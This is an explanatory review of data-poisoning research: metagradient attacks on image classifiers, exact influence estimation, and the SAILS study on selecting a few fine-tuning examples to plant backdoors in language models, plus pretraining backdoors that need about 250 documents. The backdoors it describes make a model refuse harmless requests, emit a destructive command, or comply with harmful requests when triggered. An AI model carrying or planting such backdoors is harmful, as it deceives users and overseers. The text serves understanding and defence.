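When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to ordinary training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally didn't help. REPLAY computed them exactly, but a tiny change to the data could change them completely.

The unrolling formula suggests one way this can happen. Each training step multiplies the accumulated derivative by I − ηH. If the curvature h in some direction makes ηh exceed 2, the factor is larger than 1 in size, and the derivative grows. Growth of 1% per step multiplies it by about 440 million over 2,000 steps. Corners in the network add to the problem. For example, max pooling keeps the largest of several neighboring values, so a slight change to an image can switch which value passes through. Engstrom and colleagues leave the exact relationship with numerical stability to future work.

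They do measure the problem, with a quantity they call metasmoothness. They pick a random direction in which to change the training images and train three models: one on the original images, one after a small step in that direction, and one after a second step of the same size. Then they check whether each parameter moved the same way both times. The score is

Σⱼ dⱼ sⱼ / Σⱼ dⱼ,

where dⱼ is the total distance between parameter j's first and last values, and sⱼ is 1 if its two moves had the same sign and −1 if they had opposite signs. Suppose one parameter moves by 2 and then by 1, and another moves by 2 and then by −1. Their total distances are 3 and 1, so the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. A score near 1 means that the first step's direction is a good guide to the second.

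For a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, standard procedures scored poorly. Several modest changes raised the score:

- replacing max pooling with average pooling;
- placing batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, before the activation functions instead of after them;
- making the network wider;
- scaling down the output of the last layer.

The smoothest training procedures were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and metagradients raised the validation loss much more when the victim used a smooth procedure.

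### One thousand images out of 40,000

Engstrom and colleagues tested poisoning by letting the attacker alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%). The attacker computed the metagradient from the loss on 10,000 separate validation images. Starting from the clean images, the attacker then moved every pixel a fixed amount in the direction given by the metagradient's sign, keeping the pixel values valid. Accuracy on test images that the attacker never saw fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data.

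For every update, they trained a new model with a new random initialization and data order. An update that exploited the peculiarities of one run would therefore have helped little in the next. MetaPoison had averaged over 24 networks for the same reason, but it differentiated through only two training steps. This attack differentiates through about 1,900 steps if training lasted 12 epochs (the figure in the main text), or about 2,900 if it lasted 18 (the figure in the appendix).

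A real victim has no reason to choose a metasmooth procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained a standard version of the network on the same poisoned data. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of 10.2 points, which is about 70% of the drop in the smooth network. The attack therefore needs the altered procedure mainly to compute the poison, using the smooth network as a surrogate model. The two versions were closely related, however, so the experiment does not show how the poison would affect an unfamiliar architecture.

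The attacker had other advantages. It knew all the clean training data and could change the labels to any mixture of the ten classes, such as 60% "cat" and 40% "truck", which isn't possible in a dataset with ordinary labels. It also replaced clean images instead of adding to them, but this probably matters little, since replacing images increased the damage by at most 0.25 points when Lu and colleagues compared the two on MNIST.

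Engstrom and colleagues describe their metagradient attack as an order of magnitude stronger than the best previous one. They compare it with their own run of Gradient Canceling, which lowered accuracy by less than one point. The 2023 paper on Gradient Canceling had reported a drop of 13.73 points on CIFAR-10. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that pixel values be valid. This probably explains much of it, but clipping reduced the damage on MNIST by only about 40–60%, so differences in the networks and training may also have contributed. They didn't test TGDA, which had lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points with a similar budget. The metagradient attack did two to three times as much damage as TGDA had.

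### What went wrong with earlier influence estimates

The same method can calculate the influence function of a deep network exactly. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give each training example a weight of 1 in the loss and use REPLAY to differentiate the test loss with respect to these weights. To predict the test loss after removing a group of examples, they subtract that group's derivatives from the original test loss.

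They removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.96, while the best existing methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that one metagradient is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset.

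These results narrow down the causes of the earlier failures. Both MAGIC and the older methods extrapolate along a straight line, so for removals of this size, the straight line can't have been the main problem. The older methods had the wrong slope because they calculated it from an approximate inverse Hessian at the final parameters, as if training had reached a minimum and the path there didn't matter. Bae and colleagues had also found that linearizing contributed little of the error.

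Part of the improvement comes from an easier prediction task, because Ilyas and Engstrom retrain from the same random start with the data in the same order, which removes variation that the choice of data can't explain. They tested the older methods the same way, but those methods are mostly designed to predict the average over many training runs, so the test may understate how well they do that. MAGIC also requires smooth training. Ilyas and Engstrom argue that without it, no method that adds up the effects of individual examples can predict well.

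An attacker doesn't know the victim's random initialization, so an exact derivative for one training run isn't enough. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging over several runs to study the training procedure in general. An exact derivative also doesn't help predict the effect of large changes, as in the one-parameter model.

### Selecting poisoned text for a language model

Text is discrete, so an attacker poisoning a language model can choose among many ready-made examples instead of adjusting one along a gradient. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for backdoors, in which the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. They kept the trigger, the unwanted behavior, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which poisoned examples they used. The backdoor worked on 3% to 80% of new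 inputs containing the trigger, depending on the examples chosen.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B to do one of three things when triggered: refuse harmless requests, answer them with a destructive computer command, or agree to harmful requests. In the smaller version of each test, the attacker picked two to five poisoned examples from a pool of 800 or 900 candidates and added them to 100 or 200 clean ones.

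An influence-based attacker estimates each candidate's effect separately and selects those with the highest estimates. Muhamed and colleagues compared several such methods with their own, SAILS, which learns from complete sets. SAILS fine-tunes the model on several hundred random sets, measures how well each one works, and trains a small language model to predict that result from a set's text. It then uses the predictor to rank a very large number of untested sets, tests only the top-ranked ones, and adds the results to the predictor's training data.

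The table shows how often the backdoor worked. "Runs" is the number of times the attacker fine-tuned and tested the model.

| Method | Runs | Refusal | Command | Harmful compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 10 | 38% | 52% | 0% | 30% |
| Best influence-type method on average | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| The same method | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| Best of the random sets tried | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
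| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

In the paper's headline result, SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 30 percentage points, but SAILS had 1,500 runs and those methods had 10. With equal budgets, the lead is 21 points, and the influence-type method did no better on average than trying random sets and keeping the best. That method's ranking is more useful to an attacker who can do only a few runs.

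### Why good examples don't add up to a good set

Muhamed and colleagues identify two sources of error in the influence-based approach. The estimated influence of a single example may be wrong, and even correct estimates may not sum to the examples' combined effect, because examples can duplicate or reinforce one another. A method such as MAGIC could reduce the first error but not the second.

Muhamed and colleagues' refusal experiment shows how much the combination of examples can matter. They built a set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most. The backdoor never worked with two examples, but it worked 33% of the time with three and 76% with four. The four examples that scored best individually reached 49% together, and four copies of the single best one reached 0%. Some of the sudden increase may come from how they measured success, because a model can become steadily more likely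 to refuse but not actually do so until refusal is its most likely response. They therefore trained their predictor using the loss on the unwanted response, which changes gradually.

On a smaller model with 360 million parameters, enlarging the pool from 900 candidates to 50,000 raised the scores of the sets selected by influence score but lowered their success rate from 36% to 16%. With so many candidates, the highest scores increasingly belonged to examples whose effect the method had overestimated. The success rate of SAILS rose from 60% to 68% with the larger pool, partly because it tests its top choices before settling on one.

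SAILS also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that it could access only through a company's fine-tuning service. With two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, it achieved 72%, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. Influence methods couldn't be used through the service because they need the model's gradients.

The selected sets were less reliable when conditions changed. Sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B beat random ones on six of nine other models for two tasks, and on four of nine for the third. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data but kept the poison the same, the backdoor stopped working if each training step used all the data. With the usual small batches, it still worked up to 71% of the time in individual runs. They didn't test any defenses designed to find or remove poison.

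### When a few hundred ordinary documents are enough

Attackers may not need this optimization if they can supply more text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of general text. About 250 unoptimized poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number stayed nearly constant even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

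For such an attack, the poison budget ε is a misleading measure of difficulty. The same 250 documents work about as well in a larger training set, even though they are a much smaller fraction of it. Clean text rarely contains a backdoor's trigger, so little of it counteracts the poison. Accuracy-lowering attacks on image classifiers, in contrast, have to outweigh correctly labeled clean examples.

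The two language-model studies covered different stages of training, so their counts aren't directly comparable. Careful selection is most useful to an attacker who can insert only a handful of examples into a fine-tuning set. To choose them, the attacker has to fine-tune a model hundreds of times on the victim's clean data or a good substitute, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate costs roughly $75 to $150. An attacker who can publish 250 web pages that end up in a pretraining collection doesn't need to select examples this way.
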